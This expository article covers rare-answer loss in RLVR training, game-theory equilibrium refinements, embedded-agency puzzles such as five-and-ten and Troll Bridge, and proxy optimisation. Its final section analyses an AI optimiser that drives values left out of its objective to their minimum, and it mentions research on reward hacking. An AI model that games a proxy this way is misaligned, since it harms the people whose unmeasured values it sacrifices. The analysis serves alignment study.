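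There were also real gains. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics. On three puzzle tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring, an earlier version of ProRL kept outperforming the original model up to the largest number of attempts tested.

Chance affects which questions fall into each group, but if training made no difference, gains and losses should be about equal. A more serious concern is that the checking program may test only the final answer. In thousands of attempts, a model can guess a small whole number by luck, so the original model may have got some of the lost questions right without being able to solve them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare checking errors could affect the results when many samples are drawn.

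They also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. Both methods started from the same model and dataset. Fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six maths tests, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reduced it on four. Fine-tuning can raise the probability of an answer that the model would never have written by itself.

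### How training misses a rare answer

A problem may have one common correct solution and one rare one. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a group of samples changes the model without including the rare solution. Let μ be the total probability of a correct solution, τ the probability of the rare one, and N the number of samples in the group.

The whole group misses the rare answer with probability (1 − τ)^N. Some of these groups contain only common correct answers, which happens with probability (μ − τ)^N, and others contain only wrong ones, which happens with probability (1 − μ)^N. Neither kind changes the model, so both need subtracting:

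chance of a tail miss = (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The table uses a total success rate of 0.5 and a rare correct answer with a probability of 0.01.

| Group size | Group misses the rare answer | Group misses it and changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 49% |
| 4 | 96% | 84% |
| 8 | 92% | 92% |
| 32 | 72% | 72% |
| 128 | 28% | 28% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Small groups hardly ever contain the rare answer, but half of the groups of two leave the model unchanged. Very large groups nearly always contain the rare answer. A group size of eight, a common choice, is close to the worst in this example.

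A correct answer that is missing from the sampled group usually loses probability, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1. Suppose training raises a common correct answer from 49% to 90% and shrinks all other answers in proportion. The total probability of a correct answer rises from 50% to 90.2%, but a rare correct answer that started at 1% falls to 0.2%. Its chance of appearing in the next group of eight samples falls from 7.7% to 1.6%, so it is likely to keep losing probability.

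F-GRPO reduces the size of updates on problems the model already solves often. If X of the N answers are correct, it multiplies every advantage in the group by

(1 − X/N)^γ

With γ = 0.5, a group with seven correct answers out of eight gets a multiplier of 0.35, and a group with only one gets 0.94. This slows the loss of rare answers on easy problems, where training would otherwise keep shifting probability from them to common correct answers, but it doesn't guarantee any answer a minimum probability.

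Plyusov and colleagues tested it with three models and three training algorithms. Average pass@256 on maths problems rose in all nine combinations, and pass@1 never fell. The table gives their averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
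| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

Consistent with the formula, groups of 8 lost more than groups of 2 or 32. F-GRPO recovered the loss with a quarter of the samples that groups of 32 need. But lowering the learning rate, which makes every update smaller, also recovered most of the loss. Much of F-GRPO's benefit for pass@256 therefore seems to come from changing the model less, rather than from choosing which problems to change it on.

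Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that the losses are concentrated on problems the original model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. On these problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 by an average of 39 percentage points over three training runs. If a model's success rate is 1%, 92% of groups of eight sampled answers contain no correct answer, so the problem usually gives the model nothing to learn from. Training on other problems still changes the shared parameters, which can make a correct answer disappear even though it was never marked wrong.

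Zhou's remedy is to draw eight answers from the original model before training on a problem. If none is correct, training holds the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. With this method, the number of rarely solved problems that the model could no longer solve after training fell from 654 to 91. Pass@1 also rose from 25.1% to 29.0% on the main benchmark.

### Bringing new answers within reach

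The finding that RLVR loses more than it gains has critics. ProRL argues that long enough training expands what a model can solve, and four of Wu's co-authors also worked on it. RLVR can produce real gains even if it causes a net loss, and the losses may come from training on the wrong problems.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that once a model gets one answer in eight right on a problem, more training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256 but can still concentrate probability on a few answers. If the model's true success rate is 1/8, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is already about 10^(−15). One success in eight is weaker evidence than this suggests, since a model with a success rate of 1% also gets at least one answer right in 7.7% of groups of eight.

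The experiments support the main point. A model was trained on 20 passes through the same maths problems, and early on it became able to solve some that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided much of the drop in pass@256.

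They also trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, and this raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult tests. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such groups. Their algorithm instead gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, which lowers the probability of the wrong answers the model has tried and leaves more for answers it hasn't tried. Yuan and colleagues built a method that concentrates training on seldom-solved problems. It raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on one contest, but that is a gain of only three questions out of 30. On three larger tests, the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points.

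A model can also learn to write an answer it has never sampled by getting better at the individual steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 44,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate to 95% per step, it succeeds more than a fifth of the time. Training on one problem can make a new answer to another possible because the model uses shared parameters for both, which is also how such training can erase an answer.

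This is the idea behind a curriculum, which moves from easier problems to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR can't take a model beyond its current ability because the model produces no successful answers to reinforce on harder problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an emerging consensus that RLVR mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the balance of gains and losses may differ in much larger ones.

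### Protecting every rare token or only some

If training removes too much variety, an obvious remedy is to reward variety. The usual measure is entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over all the options:

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all tokens)

An entropy bonus adds a small multiple of the entropy of the model's next-token distribution to the training objective. Like additive smoothing over a large vocabulary, it raises the probability of every unlikely token, most of which don't belong in the sentence.

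Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the entropy bonus in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. During GRPO training, the model gradually stopped using words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however" in places where they were unlikely. These words often begin a new line of reasoning, for example when the model notices a possible mistake. The bonus did not prevent this loss, and it made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common. Training also collapsed sooner with the bonus than without it.

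Their alternative, Lp-Reg, protects a token only if it meets three conditions:

- Its probability is among the lowest 1% of all tokens sampled in that batch of training (0.5% for the larger model).
- Its probability is more than 2% of the likeliest token's probability at that point in the text.
- It appeared in an answer with a negative advantage, so training would otherwise make it less likely.

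For example, if the most likely next token has a probability of 60%, the cutoff is 1.2%. Lp-Reg can then protect a "wait" with a probability of 2%, but not a "cost" with a probability of 0.1%. It makes a copy of the model's probabilities in which tokens below the cutoff have a probability of zero and the rest are scaled up to add to 1, then penalises the model for moving away from this copy.

The table shows the best average accuracy that each method reached on five maths tests at any point in training, so it doesn't show the later collapses.

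| Method | 14-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Lp-Reg | 60.2% | 52.5% |

With Lp-Reg, the larger model trained stably for 3,000 steps, using 81,204 hours of processor time. When Huang and colleagues removed Lp-Reg's cutoff, entropy rose sharply and performance collapsed. A fixed cutoff worked better than ordinary GRPO, but not as well as a cutoff that depends on the most likely token.

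Lp-Reg protects rare tokens, but treats any token below a probability threshold as noise. This assumes that useful rare tokens are usually more likely than useless ones. In the training data, words like "wait" did have a higher average probability than words like "cost", but this may not hold in every case. The method helps least when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 99%, the cutoff is almost 2%, so a correct objection with a probability of 1% gets no protection.

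Entropy bonuses have worked better in other experiments. In Plyusov's, a bonus raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.5% without lowering pass@1. In a single run by Zhou, pass@256 rose from 68.4% to 70.8%, but pass@1 fell from 25.0% to 22.9%. A bonus can therefore preserve some rare answers before noise dominates, and the outcome depends on the model, the size of the bonus and the length of training.

Entropy per token is also an unreliable guide to how varied the answers are, because a model can vary its wording more while its conclusions become less varied. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

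### Two directions of the KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all answers

KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q. Reverse KL, the standard choice in RLVR, uses the model being trained as P and the original model as Q. Forward KL swaps them. *TMPO* (2026) explains that an answer the trained model has dropped contributes nothing to reverse KL, because P is zero. In forward KL, the answer's contribution grows without limit as the trained model's probability for it approaches zero.

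Suppose the original model gives one answer a probability of 99% and another 1%. The table shows the two penalties as training reduces the rare answer's probability.

| Rare answer's new probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| One in a million | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| One in a trillion | 0.010 | 0.220 |
| 0 | 0.010 | Infinite |

Reverse KL does little to preserve the rare answer here, since it never exceeds about 0.01 even if that answer vanishes completely. But it heavily penalises a new answer to which the original model gave almost no probability. Raising such an answer from one in a billion to 50% adds about 10 to reverse KL. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that this penalty keeps the model from exploring beyond what the original could do.

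A reverse-KL penalty is convenient because, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes, estimating reverse KL requires only samples from the model in training, which the algorithm already has. But once an answer's probability is practically zero, those samples no longer include it, so the penalty can't bring it back. Making the penalty stronger doesn't solve this. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty sharply reduced reverse KL, while forward KL fell much more slowly.

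Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, made forward KL practical by collecting answers from the original model before training. They kept correct answers to problems that the model nearly always solved and used them to penalise forgetting. On other problems, the model trained without a penalty. They then trained a Llama model to write database queries:

| Training | Pass@16 on the training task | Pass@16 on other databases | Average on maths tests |
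|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Forward and reverse KL did equally well on the training task, and forward KL did better on everything else. Applying a related penalty to every problem preserved even more variety, but made the model's single best answer less accurate than with GRPO. The stored answers are sampled from the original model, so they will seldom include an answer with a probability of 1%. This method mainly protects skills the model already had.

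Forward KL has a drawback similar to that of other floors. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) observes that it often leaves noticeable probability on poor answers. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for maths, probably because forward KL kept entropy too high. But Huang's team found that forward KL clearly beat reverse KL in Lp-Reg, possibly because Lp-Reg removes the least likely tokens before applying the penalty.

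In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) warn against assuming that forward KL always preserves variety and reverse KL always destroys it. The direction of the KL penalty also changes the target distribution. With reverse KL, the ideal policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier problem, a common correct answer starts at 49%, a rare one at 1% and wrong answers at 50%. If the multiplier for correct answers is 9, the common one rises to 88.2% and the rare one to 1.8%.

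The rare answer would therefore gain probability if training could cover every answer. As Zhou also argues, it disappears in practice because training uses only a few samples at a time. However, even under the ideal policy, the common answer would remain 49 times as likely as the rare one.

Neither direction of KL guarantees rare answers a minimum probability. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that if one strategy earns sufficiently more reward than the next best, relative to the strength of the penalty, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. This holds for KL and for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL. In the table above, even the forward KL penalty rises only from 0.082 to 0.220 as the rare answer becomes a million times less likely, so a modest gain in reward can outweigh it.

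Their own method, Mesh Learning, comes closer to setting a floor. Before training, another language model lists several approaches to each problem, and the model being trained then writes a separate group of answers for each one. Every approach on the list gets a fixed share of the attempts, however unlikely the model was to choose it, but an approach missing from the list has no guaranteed share. A penalty also keeps any one approach from improving much faster than the others. The method beat the alternatives by up to 13.4 percentage points.

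## Small probabilities on moves that will not be made

A language model in training needs to keep a small probability on rare answers because they may be useful later. In game theory, small probabilities also matter for actions that no one is expected to take. Without them, a player can plan to act absurdly in an unexpected situation and still count as rational.

### Threats that cost nothing

A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A strategy is a plan for every situation the player might face. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Van Damme (2002) argues in *Strategic Equilibrium* that a theory that tells everyone how to play has to recommend a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise someone who knew the theory would have a reason to disobey it. But some Nash equilibria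 depend on threats that no rational player would carry out.

Hillas and Kohlberg's *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* includes a game that can be told as a story about cafés. A newcomer is deciding whether to open opposite an existing café. Staying away gives the newcomer 2 and the existing café's owner 5. If the newcomer opens, the owner can share the market, which gives the newcomer 4 and the owner 1, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

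In one Nash equilibrium, the owner plans a price war and the newcomer stays away, because opening would get the newcomer 0 instead of 2. The owner can't gain by changing plans, because the plan never takes effect. But if the newcomer did open, a price war would cost the owner 1, so the newcomer has no good reason to believe the threat.

Expected utility doesn't rule out the threat, because it multiplies each result by its probability. If the newcomer opens with probability p, the owner's expected results are

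plan to share: 5(1 − p) + 1 × p

plan a price war: 5(1 − p) + 0 × p

The two plans' payoffs differ by p, so they tie when p is zero, and sharing is better for any positive p, however small. Once the owner plans to share, the newcomer does better by opening.

### The trembling hand

Reinhard Selten's first remedy, in 1965, was to require an equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand alone as a separate game. This eliminates the price war. But suppose the newcomer can open in either of two ways and the owner can't tell which. The owner's decision then no longer starts a separate game, so Selten's requirement doesn't apply to it, although the threat is as empty as before.

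Selten had called equilibria that met this requirement "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten described that choice of word as premature and introduced a stricter definition. It treats each player as someone whose hand might tremble and pick the wrong action:

1. Give every action a small minimum probability, which may differ between actions.
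2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game with these minimums.
3. Lower all the minimums towards zero and see what the equilibria approach.

If some choice of minimums leads to a set of strategies in this way, those strategies form a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one, provided players don't forget what they knew or did earlier.

The effect is easiest to see in a game where each player has two actions. Both players receive the number in the cell for the actions they choose.

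| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 |

Bottom-right is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if the column player chooses Left with probability ε, the row player expects ε from Top and 0 from Bottom, so Top is better for any positive ε, even one in a trillion. By the same reasoning, Left is better for the column player if the row player chooses Top with any positive probability. If every action must have a probability of at least 1%, each player chooses the better action 99% of the time. As that minimum shrinks toward 0, the probability of top-left approaches 1.

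An epsilon-greedy agent keeps losing reward to its probability floor, whereas Selten's floor shrinks to zero and is used only to test the players' plans, so it doesn't reduce their payoffs.

A shrinking tremble can break ties but can't overcome a difference in payoffs. Suppose both players get 10 at top-left, 1 at bottom-right and 0 elsewhere. The row player now does better with Top only if the column player chooses Left with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. With smaller trembles, bottom-right remains an equilibrium, even though it gives both players a tenth of what they would get at top-left. Hillas and Kohlberg concede that this equilibrium is unintuitive but still count it as self-enforcing.

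Trembles can represent literal slips, but Hillas and Kohlberg also interpret them as slight uncertainty about what the other players will do. Dilmé's *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (2025) connects a version of Selten's concept to games with slightly different payoffs and a small chance that a player behaves in some fixed way.

The interpretation matters once somebody makes a surprising move. Suppose a player could have ended the game with a payoff of 3, but instead continues into a part of the game where nobody can get more than 2. If this was a slip, the other player should expect rational moves from then on. But it may be a sign that the player isn't rational, and then a plan that relies on rational moves could fail. Several game theorists have used cases like this to criticise the assumption that play after a surprise will be rational.

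### How likely each mistake is

Roger Myerson showed that the relative sizes of the trembles can decide which equilibria survive. His example, given in Dán's lecture notes *Computational Game Theory* (2025), adds one bad action for each player to the two-by-two game. Both players again receive the number shown.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −7 |
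| Bottom | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Middle-centre is a Nash equilibrium. To test it, suppose the column player means to choose Centre but trembles to Left with probability a and to Right with probability b. The row player then expects

Top: a − 9b

Middle: −7b

Top is better only if a is more than twice b.

| Probability of Left | Probability of Right | Expected result of Top | Expected result of Middle |
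|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | −0.00008 | −0.00007 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0091 | −0.0007 |
| 0.001% | 0.00001% | 0.0000091 | −0.0000007 |

With equal trembles, Middle stays better however small they become, so middle-centre is trembling-hand perfect. Bottom never does better than Middle, and Right never does better than Centre, yet adding these two useless actions has brought back the equilibrium that trembles removed from the smaller game.

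Myerson solved this by making larger mistakes much rarer than smaller ones. Every action still has a positive probability, but if one action would give a player less than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of strategies that meet this condition as ε shrinks to zero. When the row player is expected to choose Middle, Left gives the column player about 0 and Right gives about −7, so Right must be much less likely than Left. Once ε is below 1/2, Top is better than Middle for the row player, so middle-centre isn't proper and top-left is the only proper equilibrium.

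In *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, Myerson (1978) proved that proper equilibria always exist and that every proper equilibrium is also perfect. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that Myerson doesn't justify his assumption that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones. The assumption suits a surgeon who takes more care over the dangerous parts of an operation, but not a typist who hits "delete" as easily as the key next to it.

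Equal trembles aren't a neutral alternative, however, because using them means assuming that a player is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a harmless one. In Myerson's game, that assumption determines the answer.

### Using neglected possibilities only to break ties

Trembles require a probability for each mistake, even if that probability later shrinks to zero. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, avoid this by ranking possibilities in levels. A lexicographic probability system contains a list of probability distributions, p₁, p₂ and so on. The agent compares two options by their expected utility under p₁. If they tie, it compares them under p₂, and it continues down the list until one option is better. Words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with the second letter used only if the first letters match.

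Their main example is the throw of a die. The first level gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, the second gives each of the 12 edges 1/12, and the third gives each of the eight corners 1/8. Landing on an edge is then infinitely less likely than landing on a face, but still possible.

In the two-by-two game, the row player can believe at the first level that the column player will certainly choose Right, and at the second that the column player will choose Left. Top and Bottom tie at the first level. At the second, Top gives 1 and Bottom gives 0, so the row player chooses Top, just as with trembles. In a companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel prove that an equilibrium of a two-player game is trembling-hand perfect exactly when some beliefs of this kind support it and give every action positive probability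 at some level.

Proper equilibrium also requires that if one action is worse for a player than another, the opponent treat the worse action as infinitely less likely. In Myerson's game, this means treating Left as infinitely more likely than Right. Top and Middle do equally well against Centre, and Top does better than Middle against Left, so the player choosing between them picks Top without considering Right.

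The levels also keep large stakes on unlikely outcomes from swaying an agent's choice. In a variation on the die example, bet A pays $1.01 if the die shows a 1. Bet B pays $1 if the die shows a 2, plus a separate prize if the die lands on any edge. The table compares an agent that gives the edges a total probability of one in a million with an agent that puts them on the second level.

| A's prize | B's prize for an edge | Choice if edges have a probability of one in a million | Choice if edges are on the second level |
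|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1 | B | B |
| $1.01 | $1,000 | A | A |
| $1.01 | $1 million | B | A |
| $1.01 | $1 trillion | B | A |

With ordinary probabilities, a prize above about $1,667 makes up for B's smaller payout on a face, but with levels no finite prize does. This blocks Pascal's mugging, because nobody can exploit the agent by describing an enormous reward for something it places on a lower level.

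The same rule can make the agent reckless. A householder who puts a flood on the second level wouldn't pay one penny to insure a £300,000 house, or even to save a whole city from the flood, because the penny is a certain loss at the first level.

Blume and colleagues show that, for a fixed, finite set of options, sufficiently small ordinary probabilities lead to the same strict preferences as levels. The two approaches lead to different preferences when someone can keep raising the stakes, because a probability that was small enough to matter only in a tie may then decide the choice.

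How often a lower level affects a decision depends on how often options tie. Ties are common in game theory, because all plans for a situation that never arises give the same result. They are rare when an agent compares prices or measurements, so the agent will usually act as if everything below the first level were impossible.

A lower level differs from a probability of zero when the agent learns something that the first level ruled out. In Blume and colleagues' system, the agent learns by discarding every level that gave the evidence a probability of zero and applying Bayes' rule to the others. If the die lands on an edge, the second level becomes the first. But if the first level allows the evidence, the order of the levels stays the same. A high reading on the river gauge, which can happen without a flood, would leave the householder's flood on the second level. Water in the living room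 might move it up, but by then it would be too late to buy insurance. Blume and colleagues show that their system is equivalent to one with infinitesimal probabilities, which have the same defect.

### Allowing for one's own mistakes

A player may also need to consider its own trembles. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example by Jean-François Mertens in which two people, here called Ann and Ben, agree on the right decision but must vote on who will make it. If both vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for themselves, they toss a coin. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically.

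Suppose Ann would choose wrongly by accident 2% of the time, and Ben 1%. The table shows the chance of a wrong decision.

| | Ben votes for Ann | Ben votes for himself |
|---|---|---|
| Ann votes for herself | 2% | 1.5% |
| Ann votes for Ben | 0% | 1% |

Ann should vote for Ben. If she ignored her own mistakes, the top row would be 0% and 0.5%, and she should vote for herself. Selten's definition includes players' trembles in their own later moves, so in every perfect equilibrium of this game at least one person votes for the other. That makes sense if the mistakes are real, but if the trembles are only a mathematical device, it is strange for Ann to give up control because of them.

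### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can get into worse trouble if it uses predictions about its own behaviour to work out what each action would lead to. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it should obviously take the $10.

Suppose the agent understands its own program well enough to know that it won't take the $10. It wants to know how much money it would get if it did:

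P(gets $10 given takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10)

Both probabilities on the right are zero, so the formula leaves the consequences of the action undefined, as in the price war.

An agent that relies on logical proof can reach a definite answer that is wrong. Suppose it searches for a proof of what it would get from each bill. If it finds a proof that the $5 bill brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

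S: If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

The argument for S uses Löb's theorem, under which a formal system can prove S if it can prove that "S is provable in that system" implies S.

1. Suppose S is provable. An agent with enough time will find the proof and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The second half of S is therefore true too.
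4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove S.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the agent's reasoning is valid, so more thought won't correct the mistake. The agent rejects the $10 because it believes it would get nothing by taking it, and in formal logic that belief counts as true only because the agent rejects the $10.

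### Exploring to find out

No agent can be completely sure that its hardware will work, so the probability of taking the $10 is positive, but that doesn't make the predicted consequences sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would probably also do many harmful things. The agent therefore expects the right path to end badly, even if the path itself is safe.

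A stronger remedy is to make the agent take every action with some small probability, as in epsilon-greedy exploration. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 and see that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of its next one.

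Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Suppose the job pays 50 and the goods the guard could steal are worth 100. An applicant who steals only in rare, random experiments may still get the job, and will find that stealing raises the total payoff from 50 to 150. But an applicant who concludes that stealing is a good policy won't get the job, and will earn 0.

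### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, a thought experiment based on results by Sam Eisenstat, this difference can harm the agent. The agent can cross a bridge, worth 10, or wade through a stream, worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, for a result of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as random exploration or faulty logic. The bridge holds if the agent crosses because it has correctly judged crossing to be best.

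For a simple learning agent that doesn't reason about itself, the outcome depends on its initial estimate of the value of crossing. If the estimate is high, the agent crosses on purpose, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If the estimate is low, it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge explodes every time. Its estimate then stays low, because it has accurate data about crossing while exploring but none about crossing on purpose.

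An agent that reasons logically about its own program ends up avoiding the bridge wherever it starts:

1. Suppose it can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. It will then prefer the stream. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, or its logic must be inconsistent.
3. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing does lead to −10.
4. The agent has shown that if it can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that crossing leads to −10.

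The agent is certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, it would expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8, from crossing. Experience may not prevent this, because an agent that discovers logical facts gradually could cross safely for years, then find the proof and never deliberately cross again.

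The agent has some reason to be wary of this bridge, because it relies on a logical system of a kind that can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But that doesn't justify certainty that crossing will end in disaster. A chess player should judge a move by what it does on the board. A player who reasons "I would have to be mad to make that move, and a mad player would lose" may reject the best move available.

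Removing the rules that keep the agent unsure of its own actions can bring back faulty proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem, but keeping the rules leaves the agent vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Similar situations can arise in practice, because employers, customers and rivals, like the troll, often respond to why someone acts as well as to what they do.

People seem to manage without a formal solution. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone who knows they will take the $10 might imagine taking the $5 just as absurdly, thinking "I'd have to be blind" to do it. This prediction does no harm, because it still leads them to take the $10.

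## Values an objective omits or a learner has ruled out

An agent that has accurate beliefs and tries every action can still do harm if its objective leaves out something people care about. Leaving a value out of a weighted sum gives it a weight of zero. An agent that learns its objective from people can make a similar mistake by ruling out the hypothesis that matches what they want.

### How optimisation uses up an omitted value

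Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a human who relies on a robot to improve the world. They assume that:

- The human cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- Every attribute takes up some of a limited resource, and none can fall below a certain minimum.
- The robot's objective, called the proxy, covers only some of the attributes.
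- The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. The proxy doesn't depend on the omitted attributes, so the robot lowers them only to free resources. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

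Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four scores. No score can go below zero, and limits on space and attention keep the sum of the squared scores at or below 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the site starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being.

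| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy improves the site at first but eventually leaves it worse than it started. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which predicts that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some point makes the true objective worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the same rise and fall in the true objective across a wide range of simulated environments, and derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the fall.

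If the human cares little about an omitted attribute, driving it to its minimum does little harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The first condition holds if, for example, each attribute contributes value separately and each extra unit adds less value for the resources it takes than the one before. The robot then keeps increasing some attributes even when further increases add little value, using resources taken from an attribute that matters a great deal.

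In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved a related result, that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their analysis to AI and argues that some distortion is inevitable whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. The amount of harm still depends on whether the omitted values compete with the measured ones.

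### Whether a small weight is enough

The obvious remedy is to give the omitted value a small weight. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of a resource between two values with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, like the town council with its two districts. If the first gets x units and the second gets y, the agent maximises

0.99 × f(x) + 0.01 × f(y)

where f describes how the benefit grows with the amount. If the benefit is proportional to the amount, the first value again gets everything. Otherwise the agent stops where one more unit would add the same weighted benefit on either side. For square roots, this means

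0.99/√x = 0.01/√y, so y/x = (0.01/0.99)² = 1/9,801

and for logarithms

0.99/x = 0.01/y, so y/x = 1/99

| How the benefit grows | Second value's units at a weight of 0.01 | At a weight of 0.0001 | Weight it needs to get 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0 | 0 | Over 50% (it then gets all 100) |
| Square root | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 19% |
| Logarithm | 1 | 0.01 | 5% |
| −1/amount | 9.1 | 1 | 0.3% |
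| In proportion, with an outcome floor of 5 | 5 | 5 | Any |

The shape of the objective matters as much as the weight. In the first row, the second value gets nothing at a weight of 49%, just as it would at zero, and gets everything at 51%. With −1/amount, which falls without limit as the amount approaches zero, even a weight of one in ten thousand is enough for the second value to get a whole unit.

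An outcome floor works whatever the weight and the shape, but only if the agent can measure the value. In this example the floor also lowers the weighted total from 99 to 94.1. That loss is reasonable if the weight of 0.01 may be a mistake, but it achieves nothing if the second value deserves no weight. Twenty values with a floor of 5 each would use up all 100 units and leave the agent no choices to make.

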